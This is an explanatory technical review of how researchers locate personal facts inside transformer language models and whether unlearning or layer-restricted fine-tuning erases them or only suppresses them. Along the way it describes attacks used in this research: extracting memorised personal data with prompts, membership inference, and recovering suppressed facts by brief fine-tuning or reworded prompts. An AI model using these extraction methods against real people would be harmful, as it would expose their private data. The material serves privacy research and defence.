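# Which layers of a transformer language model hold sensitive entity information, and whether fine-tuning only those layers suppresses it

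## Personal facts in a language model and what it means to suppress them

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, some of which give people's names alongside their phone numbers, home addresses or diagnoses. With the right prompt, the model can reproduce such a fact, which researchers call regeneration or regurgitation. Sensitive entity information means facts about an identifiable person or organisation that ought to stay private.

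Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Developers could comply by retraining a model from scratch without the documents that contain the data, but this costs far too much to repeat for every request, so they look for ways to change the trained model. A model is a stack of similar layers, and one approach is to find the layers that hold a fact and retrain only those. Whether this can work depends on what it means for a layer to hold a fact and what counts as removing the fact.

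### From the prompt to the number

The person named in the prompt "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?" is fictional. Researchers invent people like her, give them random numbers and train a model on their biographies, so that they know exactly where the model got each fact.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input embedding is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the prompt. This gives each token in the prompt a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters. At this stage the vector for "Azure" is the same whether the word is a surname or a colour.

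The vectors then pass through the layers, also called blocks. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has 32 of them, numbered 0 to 31, so that its lower layers are roughly 0–10, its middle layers 11–21 and its upper layers 22–31. Each block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and each part adds its result to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, for a vector h:

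h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. At the end of the prompt, it adds in a weighted mixture of information from all the earlier positions, so the vector there can combine information about "Azure" with information about "Social Security". The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

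The output layer, which follows the last block, uses a second large matrix to turn the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write this as V = WR + b, where R is the final vector, W the matrix, b a fixed offset and V the list of scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, where the probability of token i is exp(V_i) divided by the sum of exp(V_j) over all tokens j. The model outputs a token, perhaps "900", the software appends it to the prompt, and the computation runs again for the next digits.

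"Where is the number?" can mean either which weights produce it or at what depth the hidden states begin to carry it. The weights are the same for every prompt, while the hidden states are vectors computed afresh for each one. The two questions can have different answers. One way to look for those answers is causal tracing, which corrupts the input and restores single internal states to see which ones bring the right output back.

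### Recall, association and guesswork

A model can give the right answer without having stored it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can output a personal fact. In verbatim memorisation, the model completes a training text when given the words that came just before the fact. In associative memorisation, which the Federica Azure prompt tests, the model supplies the fact when a researcher's prompt gives the person's name or other details. In extractable memorisation, the model outputs a real phone number, for example, in response to a generic request with no target, such as "Please list some phone numbers".

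They worry that prompts often give the answer away. They measure this with an overlap cue, which is the length of the longest unbroken string that the target shares with the prompt, divided by the length of the target. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and take a weighted average. If the prompt asks for Federica Azure's email address and the answer is federica_azure@me.com, the cue is about 0.93, and a model trained on no data about her could guess the address. If the prompt asks for her Social Security number, the cue is zero.

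Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages, using names, emails and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of the emails and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. The average cue score, which measures how much the prompt gives away the answer, was 0.90 for the emails it got right and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. Among prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the completion rate for emails was nearly zero. For many of the phone numbers completed correctly, the prompt already contained a fax number that differed by only one or two digits.

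Association succeeded even less often, at 0.06 per cent for emails and under 0.01 per cent for phone numbers. About 80 per cent of the successes were addresses at large public providers, mainly Gmail, and most of these were built from the owner's name. Generic requests had a true-positive rate below 0.3 per cent in the largest model. The study's most persuasive evidence that most of the apparent leakage was pattern completion comes from a control test. On 16,826 examples outside the training data, the hit rate rose with the cue in almost exactly the same way as on the training examples.

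This result, however, applies to pretraining and to attackers who see only a model's outputs. The cue filter also excludes any fact that a model has memorised but could also have guessed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries in which patients' names appeared only in the input and were irrelevant to the task. They then gave the models the true preceding text plus the first letter of the name. For Llama 3.2 1B, correct extractions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct extractions fell from 83 to 48. How often a name occurred in the data explained less than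 24 per cent of the variation in how often it was extracted, so repetition is a poor guide to who is at risk.

Most work on removing personal facts uses models fine-tuned on facts about invented people. This makes the experiments clean, because the models certainly contain the facts. But the models have learned these facts much more thoroughly than a typical web-trained model has learned a typical person's phone number.

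### Forget sets, retain sets and three losses

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set F holds the examples to remove, and the retain set R holds examples whose knowledge the model must keep. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the changed model should ideally behave like one trained on the retain set alone.

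Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss. The ordinary loss on a set of examples S, written L(S), is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over S. Three unlearning losses recur in this literature.

Gradient ascent: −L(F)

Gradient difference: −L(F) + L(R)

Negative preference optimisation (NPO): (2/β) × the average over F of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Gradient ascent updates the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Gradient difference does the same while also training the model normally on the retain set. In NPO, p_old is the probability the original model gave to the sensitive answer, p_new is the probability the changed model gives it, and β is a positive constant.

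The loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound, so it can keep falling even when the model has almost stopped giving Federica's number, and each step is about as strong as the last. The model drifts away from its starting point and produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. NPO weakens the steps as the answer becomes less likely. Its gradient is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p_new/p_old. At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

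Each of these losses produces a proposed change to every weight in the network. Layer-restricted fine-tuning applies these changes only in chosen layers and freezes the rest.

### TOFU and SemEval-2025 Task 4

Two test beds are used often. The older is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the field's de facto standard. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all, and fine-tuned models on them. An unlearning method must then remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and keep what it learned about the others.

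TOFU measures model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one very low number pulls the whole score down. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, adjusting for length. They compute the same ratios for a model never trained on those authors, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from one distribution. The p-value is the forget quality, so a high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two sets.

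None of the four baseline methods did well. When Llama-2-7B had to forget just two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01, which is a bad result because a test with only 40 questions should be easy to pass. With larger forget sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but the resulting models were useless. Zhang and colleagues later got reasonable results with NPO-based methods, even when the model had to forget half of the data.

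TOFU's facts are things like birthplaces, genres and parents' professions. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, built a benchmark that includes the identifiers people worry about, and it became the basis of a competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,387 documents, made up of invented short stories, invented biographies and real Wikipedia biographies, and split them about evenly between forget and retain sets. Each invented biography contains a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a Social Security number beginning with 900, a prefix no real Social Security number has.

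The competition tests each document in two ways. In the regurgitation test, the model continues the text from a random point in its second half, and ROUGE-L measures the overlap with the original. In the knowledge test, the model answers a question like the Federica Azure one, and only an exact match counts. Three kinds of document, two tests and two sets give twelve numbers. The organisers flip the forget-set numbers so that higher is always better, then take the harmonic mean of all twelve as the task aggregate. The final score is the average of this aggregate, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a score for resistance to membership inference, an attack that uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. If AUC is the attack's success rate, where 0.5 is chance, the resistance score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. A 7B entry also had to keep its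 MMLU accuracy above 0.371, three quarters of the starting value, so that it could not win by destroying the model's general abilities.

Every invented email address has the form firstname_lastname@me.com, so a model that no longer stores Federica Azure's address could still infer it from the pattern in the retained people's addresses. The exact-match test would count that as a failure to forget. The phone numbers and the last six digits of the Social Security numbers are more reliable evidence of forgetting.

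### Why silence is weak evidence of erasure

Suppression stops a model from stating a fact, while erasure removes the fact so that nobody can recover it. A low regeneration score shows only suppression, and only for the prompts and token selection method tested. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting" that arises because tests usually take the single most likely token at each step. A small change to the model that ranks a wrong digit first is enough for a perfect score, even if the right digit is a close second and may still appear when someone samples several answers.

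The competition produced a starker case. On the 7B model, the team ZJUKLAB had the best task aggregate among the top five, 0.944, but a membership score of only 0.048, which implies that the attack's AUC was either about 0.98 or about 0.02. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was still partly in the weights. However, the score doesn't distinguish between the two values, and an AUC near zero would mean that training had made the forgotten texts so improbable that they stood out. Both values are far from the 0.5 expected of a model that never saw the texts. The attack also used only the Wikipedia biographies, so it gives no direct evidence about the Social Security numbers.

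Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how a fact can disappear from a model's output but remain in its hidden states. Softmax depends only on differences between token scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output. Let W be the matrix that maps the final hidden state to token scores, and suppose there is a direction v for which Wv is nearly the same for all tokens. Anything the final hidden state encodes along v then barely affects the output. They prove that the information about the sensitive answer in the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v, where ε measures how far Wv is from constant. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not involve W, so it can be arbitrarily large even when the output contains none.

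To test whether models still hold facts after unlearning, researchers trained a new output layer, or probe, on the hidden states at each depth, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One question asked in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, LLaMA2-7B answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 of 32 gave the correct year, 2005. A probe can learn some answers from its own training, so its results show leakage only where they exceed what it would get from a model that never saw the forget set.

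Suppressed facts can also resurface. In the same study, 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set brought back much of what the baseline methods had apparently removed. The size of that part matters because fine-tuning on the whole set would teach the facts even to a model that had never known them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) includes a test that fine-tunes on the whole forget set once, so in that test only unusually fast recovery is evidence that the facts had remained. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns that a model may also stop mentioning a person directly but still reveal them when prompted indirectly.

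Some authors now want the terminology to distinguish suppressing information from removing it. *Position* (2026) classifies gradient ascent as output suppression rather than machine unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle grade between suppression and true forgetting, in which the internal trace is weaker but still present, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression, the lowest grade.

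The distinction matters for layer-restricted fine-tuning because training a layer doesn't change the hidden states computed before it. For a given prompt, training only the output layer leaves every hidden state unchanged, and training only layers 20 to 31 leaves the outputs of layers 0 to 19 unchanged. It follows, without any experiment, that a probe can still read whatever it could read from those states before training, even if the model no longer outputs facts about Federica Azure.

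## How researchers find the layers involved in a fact

Researchers start with a prompt that the model answers correctly. They can then read the model's hidden states, change those states and see how the answer responds, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each layer's weights. These methods measure different things, so they often identify different layers for the same fact.

### The logit lens

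The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output layer's matrix W to the hidden state after any layer l, not just the last:

scores_l = W × Norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream at one token position, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies just before the output layer. The result ranks the whole vocabulary at each depth, showing how early the correct digits of a phone number reach the top.

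The lens reads the middle states as if they were already in the format the output layer uses. If a layer encodes the number in a form that only later layers convert into token scores, the lens misses it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes internal vectors that steer a model towards the right answer even though the lens can't read that answer from them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top-ranked tokens in the early layers are mostly very common ones. The tuned lens, a variant from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), reduces such errors by training a small conversion step for each layer.

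The lens can also give false positives. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. "Seattle" was among the ten top-ranked tokens as early as layer 3. But when they reworded the prompt so that "downtown" came near the start, the early "Seattle" disappeared, so the model had probably only associated "Seattle" with "downtown". Even a genuine reading may not match the model's output, because later layers can overwrite it (*PatchLens*, 2026).

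### Probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for leftover facts with probes. Researchers train a probe on labelled hidden states from one layer, then test it on other hidden states from that layer. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can learn whatever format a layer uses. Training one at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a remedy for probes that learn the answers from their own training. Researchers compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, which it can solve only by memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a test without this comparison would have wrongly counted object colours as readable in all six models. For private facts, the people in the test set should also be absent from the probe's training set, or the probe may memorise their numbers.

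A probe can score highly at layer 20 even if that layer contributed nothing, because the residual stream may have carried the information from a much earlier layer (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026). The model also may not use the information. In one of that study's tests on Gemma-2-2B, removing the components that mattered only to the probe never flipped the model's prediction, while removing those that mattered only to the prediction flipped it 92 per cent of the time and hardly changed the probe's score. Low accuracy is weak evidence that a fact is absent. With a linear probe, it shows only that no linear readout worked at that point in the model (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

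### Causal tracing

Causal tracing tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and they save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model usually loses the answer.
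3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state, at one token position and one layer, with its saved clean version. The later layers then run as usual.

The effect of the state at position t and layer l is the probability that it brings back:

Effect(t, l) = p(answer | noisy name, state (t, l) restored) − p(answer | noisy name)

In an example with invented probabilities, a 32-layer model gives the next digits of Federica Azure's Social Security number a probability of 0.80. Adding noise to her name lowers the probability to 0.04. Restoring the state at "Azure" after layer 12 raises it to 0.42. The effect of restoring this one state is therefore 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38, which is half of the 0.76 that the noise removed.

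Restoring the state at "Azure" after layer 25 might raise the probability only to 0.05, because attention has by then copied the information from "Azure" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Restoring the state at the end of the prompt after layer 25 might raise the probability to 0.76. Restoring "Azure" at layer 0 would also have little effect, because "Federica" would still be corrupted. The effect at the name can therefore peak at a middle depth.

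Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. The largest recovery was at layer 15 of 48, on the border between the lower and middle thirds. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output. Other influential states were in the upper layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

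Individual facts vary widely around these averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and many of them peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Benz and colleagues traced a single fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on how they worded the prompt. They tried only a few examples, but shifts this large make it hard to assign a fact to one layer.

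The type of corruption also affects the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swapped in a different name instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". Across 145 pairs of prompts, the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. They suspect that heavy noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping names. However, they don't dismiss the results from noise, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

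Researchers often restore several neighbouring MLP layers at once, because restoring a single layer may have little effect. Hase and colleagues use a window of five layers by default, so a result for "layer 15" covers layers 13 to 17. Zhang and Nanda found that windows like this give more pronounced peaks than adding up the effects of single layers.

### Removing a layer

Causal tracing tests whether a clean state is enough to bring an answer back, while ablation, or knockout, tests whether the model needs a layer to produce the answer. In ablation, researchers run the normal prompt, replace the output of one layer's attention or MLP part, and measure how far the score for the correct answer falls. The replacement can be zeros, an average output, or the output from an unrelated prompt. The choice of replacement can change which parts of a model look important, according to earlier work cited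 in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

If the answer's score falls only slightly when a layer is removed, that doesn't prove the layer was unimportant, because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds directly to the answer's score, then compared this with the total effect of removing the layer. If nothing compensated, removing a layer should lower the score by at least its direct contribution, but the two measures disagreed in most layers. In one example, removing the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

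Some MLPs in the upper layers also normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops raising it. In the middle layers, these two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2.0 points would lower the final score by only 0.6. Rescaling can also hide damage, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) showed by removing part of the last attention layer in Pythia-160M, where no later attention or MLP part could compensate.

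Ablation can also exaggerate a layer's role in a particular fact. Zhang and Nanda note that the MLP in layer 0 of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. Removing it would make the model worse at nearly everything, including giving Federica's number. A useful ablation test therefore compares the effect on the fact with the effect on unrelated prompts.

### Gradient size

Tracing a ten-token prompt through 32 layers takes 320 restored runs. Gradients are much cheaper, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give a value for every weight. For layer l with weights θ_l, the size of the gradient is

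G_l = ‖∇_θ_l log p(answer | prompt)‖

which measures how strongly a tiny change to that layer's weights could change the probability of the answer. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, uses this same gradient with the sign reversed. With plain gradient steps, G_l therefore predicts how much each layer will change in the first step.

But a large gradient doesn't show that a layer stores the fact. Changing a layer that only passes the number along can also disrupt the answer, and a layer can have a larger total gradient simply because it has more weights. The gradient of log p also shrinks towards zero as the probability of the answer approaches 1, so the facts a model has memorised best can give the weakest signal.

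Comparing the gradients for two kinds of question is more informative. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Identity Lives* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, after fine-tuning it on profiles of people. They squared each weight's gradient for questions about private details, such as where a person lives, and for questions about visible features, such as hair colour. The two patterns overlapped least in the MLPs of the language part of the model, so they concluded that changing these MLPs was least likely to damage the model's vision.

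Integrated gradients, another gradient method, adds up gradients as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the real prompt. Meng and colleagues found it less informative than causal tracing.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

Methods that read or restore hidden states show which states carry a fact, but not which weights store it. If the MLP in layer 5 adds Federica's number to the stream at "Azure", the states after layers 6, 7 and 8 will also contain the number unless a later layer cancels it. Restoring the state after layer 12 could then bring back the answer even if the weights of layer 12 store nothing about her. Because training changes weights, knowing which states carry a fact doesn't reliably show which layers to train.

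Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem with an extra test. They restored an early state at the subject's name but held all later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers lost little of theirs. This suggests that the answer depends on the MLPs in between. But this test, too, changed only the results of computations and not the weights. Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where a model carries information but doesn't show where to intervene to change the fact.

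### Moving weights between models

A more direct test of storage uses two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on a fact and one that never saw it. Researchers copy some of the weights from the first into the second and check whether the second can now give the answer. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, which they later presented as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, developed a version that can switch weights at each token. The model might use its original weights for most of a prompt but the fine-tuned weights while it processes a name. For each component c (a layer or a single matrix) and token position t, the rule is:

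weights used = fine-tuned weights of c if mask(c, t) = 1, otherwise the original weights of c

Unlike causal tracing, this leaves the incoming residual stream in place and changes only the computation that the model performs on it.

They fine-tuned four models with 16 to 48 layers on almost 10,000 short texts naming actors who had appeared together in invented films. They then prompted the models with unfinished sentences like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

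Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. These two places correspond to two routes to the fact. In the enrichment route, the model adds the fact to the residual stream while it processes the name. In the recall route, it retrieves the fact at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. In Gemma, a Google model with 18 layers, the recall route alone gave 53 per cent accuracy, against 100 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model. In GPT-2 XL, the enrichment route alone gave 28 per cent.

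To find the layers involved in recalling a fact, researchers had to separate knowledge of the fact from knowledge of how to answer such questions. A model trained only on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A", so they trained one model on both orders and another on a single order. Both models learned the type of sentence, but only the first learned the reversed facts. The researchers then copied weights between the two models at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, together with the attention output matrix, recovered most of the missing accuracy. Leaving out that matrix lowered accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama.

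This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can store a fact in more than one place, including upper layers that a search focused on the subject's name would miss. However, the accuracy figures are based on lenient scoring. In one Gemma example using only the recall route, the correct name had a probability of 0.008 and "John" had 0.901, but the result counted as a success because the correct name ranked fifth. Gentler fine-tuning, with ordinary text mixed in, also made each route weaker on its own. Finally, the method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, which is rarely available for facts learned during pretraining.

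Ko and colleagues ran a similar test on personal identities in LLaVA-1.5-7B by copying weights from the model fine-tuned on the profiles into the original model. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80 per cent of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100, so the contributions seem to overlap.

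When researchers copied the MLPs one layer at a time from the bottom up, layers 8–15 of 32 gave the largest gains. Causal tracing of the MLPs had peaked at layers 7–12 when they swapped the person's photograph, but at layers 0–5 when they swapped the person's name. Tracing therefore closely matched storage only for faces. The copying order may also have affected the gains, because each layer's gain depends on the layers already copied below it.

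### Why two methods can give different layers

Suppose that a 32-layer model retrieves Federica's number in three steps. The MLP in layer 5 adds the number to the residual stream at "Azure", attention in layer 18 copies it to the end of the prompt, and the MLP in layer 24 turns it into high scores for the right digits. Layers 18 and 24 do the same for everyone's number, and only the weights in layer 5 are specific to Federica. In this invented case, accurate measurements would give these results:

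| Method | Layers | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights | 5 | Only these weights are specific to Federica |
| Causal tracing at "Azure" | 5–17 | The state carries the number until attention copies it |
| Probe at "Azure" | 5 onwards | The number stays readable unless a later layer cancels it |
| Logit lens at the end of the prompt | 24 onwards | The number is now in the output layer's format |
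| Removing a layer | 5, 18 and 24 | The answer depends on all three, though a backup could hide one |
| Gradient size | Possibly 5, 18 and 24 | Small changes to any of them could alter the answer |

Real models show similar gaps. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", Benz and colleagues found that causal tracing pointed to layer 7 of GPT-2 XL. With the logit lens, "South", the start of "South Africa", ranked first only at about layer 42. Both results can be right, because tracing identifies states that restore the answer, while the lens shows the depth at which the answer becomes readable as a word.

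The difference affects what fine-tuning a single layer can achieve. In the invented case, training only layer 24 would leave the number in the states at "Azure" and could damage the model's answers about other people. Training only layer 5 could remove the number at its source, unless the model had stored a second copy in its upper layers.

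## Input embeddings and lower layers

In the invented example of Federica's number, only the weights in layer 5 were specific to her. Several studies of real models also point to the lower layers, though most examined ordinary text rather than personal data. The exception is SHA256, a competition entry that trained only the lower layers to remove facts about invented people.

### Following memorised text through training

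In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied which layers are involved when a model memorises a text and when it forgets one. They used six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

Each training step moves the weights slightly, which raises or lowers the loss on any given text x. Eichin and colleagues split that change into contributions from different sources, such as a particular training text or weight decay, a routine that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. For each source:

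change in loss on x = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the loss on x changes as the weights move, calculated as the length of the loss gradient averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Update size is how far the source moves the weights. Alignment is a cosine that is positive when the source moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on x.

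With hypothetical values of 2 for sensitivity and 0.1 for update size, an update with an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06. If later updates on other training data have an alignment of −0.05, each raises the loss by 0.01, so six of them cancel that reduction. The calculation is a sum over weights, so it also gives each layer's share of the change in loss.

The researchers compared four groups of 32 texts per model. Two groups contained memorised texts, meaning that the model could reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. One of these groups contained "recited" texts, which appeared more than five times in the training data, and the other contained "recollected" texts, which appeared at most five times. The two control groups were split by frequency in the same way but contained texts the model had not memorised. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers inserted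 the texts into a batch of real training data and simulated one update.

In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, a text's alignment with its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts during most of training, compared with about 0.25 for recollected texts and 0.18 for the controls. For memorised texts, both sensitivity and alignment were highest in the lower layers, and the MLPs contributed most of the alignment.

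In layers 0–3 in particular, weight decay and updates from other training data pushed the model toward forgetting recited texts. Both affected recollected texts much less. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see recited texts repeatedly because other training keeps overwriting them in the lower layers. The effect was weaker in larger models.

To test whether the weights they had identified mattered, they added up each weight's contribution to learning the 64 memorised texts, set the most influential weights to zero and checked whether the model could still continue the texts. In Pythia-1B, zeroing roughly 16,000 of the 800 million weights outside the embeddings (about 0.002 per cent) was enough to prevent this. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the control texts by less than 0.1. Results were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

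Most of the zeroed weights were in attention, even though alignment had been highest in the MLPs. In Pythia-1B, zeroing one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention) in layer 0 left only 6 of the 64 texts extractable. But it also raised the loss on the control texts by about 0.25, which makes each correct token about 22 per cent less likely on average. No single head had this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

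This is good evidence that a small set of weights can be necessary for reciting text. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could remove one person's data this way, because the experiment included no memorised text that the model was supposed to keep. The zeroed weights may be involved in reciting memorised text in general, and the result for the single head makes that more likely. The researchers also prompted the models only with each text's original opening, so other prompts might still have produced the texts.

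The sample also contained little personal data, because a filter rejected texts with more than five digits, which rules out almost every phone number and Social Security number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports that, when given the text that came before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly and Pythia-160M reproduced 2.7 per cent. No one has tested whether the layers that matter for general text also matter for these identifiers.

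### Earlier evidence from gradients and paired models

Two studies from 2024 had already linked memorised text to the lower layers. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. They found 442 paragraphs that the model could complete exactly for 50 tokens and compared their gradients with those of paragraphs it had not memorised. Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected, but those gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers.

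The researchers next fine-tuned the model to raise its loss on memorised paragraphs while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs the same. Training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients removed more memorised text than training all the weights, and did less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1 per cent didn't work, so the gradients did identify useful weights. But the researchers chose individual weights regardless of layer, which is different from training a whole layer.

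Head 2 in layer 1 stood out from the other components. It attends mostly to the rarest words in a passage, and Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses these words as a signature to look up the rest of the paragraph. A person's name could work the same way, but their examples of memorised paragraphs are boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms and baseball trademark notices.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They took a partly trained Pythia model and continued training two copies on the same data, except that one copy also repeatedly saw some new passages. They then moved internal states from the copy that had memorised the passages into the control copy. For each MLP or attention part, they calculated:

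R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is how often the control copy gives the next memorised token when it receives that part's output from the other copy. For p_in, it receives only the part's input and processes it with its own weights, and for p_none it receives neither. If p_out, p_in and p_none were 60, 25 and 10 per cent, R would be (25 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.3. A low R means that the part's weights changed in a way that mattered for the passage.

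In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, R was above 0.5 for most components. It fell to about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, so these are the most likely places for the memorised information. Even there, weights never trained on the passages accounted for about a third of the effect. Moving states at any one layer rarely produced more than the first one or two memorised tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorised text is tied to a model's general language ability and can't be isolated in particular weights. This may be less true of a Social Security number, because grammar doesn't help predict random digits.

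They also tested whether the removal held when the prompt changed. They applied gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning to GPT-Neo 125M, following the setup of Stoehr and colleagues, then prompted it with about 1,000 variants of each original prompt. Some variants started or ended at a different point, and others replaced words with similar ones. After sparse fine-tuning, the model reproduced an average of 23 of the 50 memorised tokens from the original prompt. With the best variant, it reproduced 36 when the prompt's boundaries moved and 34 when the wording changed. Across the two methods, the variants raised the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full from 22 to 56 per cent, which indicates that much of the apparent removal was suppression.

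Higher layers also affect memorised text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) points out that other researchers reduced verbatim output by switching off attention in the highest layers.

### Whether the input embeddings hold facts

The model uses the same input embedding row every time a token appears, so the row for "Azure" is a poor place to store the phone number of one woman with that name. Her first name and surname also have separate rows, and the model can't combine them until the attention layers above. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), which describes a method for making a model forget the novels, calls it naive to replace the embedding of "Harry" with that of "Jon", because the aim is to remove the link between the character and magic, and the name can stay.

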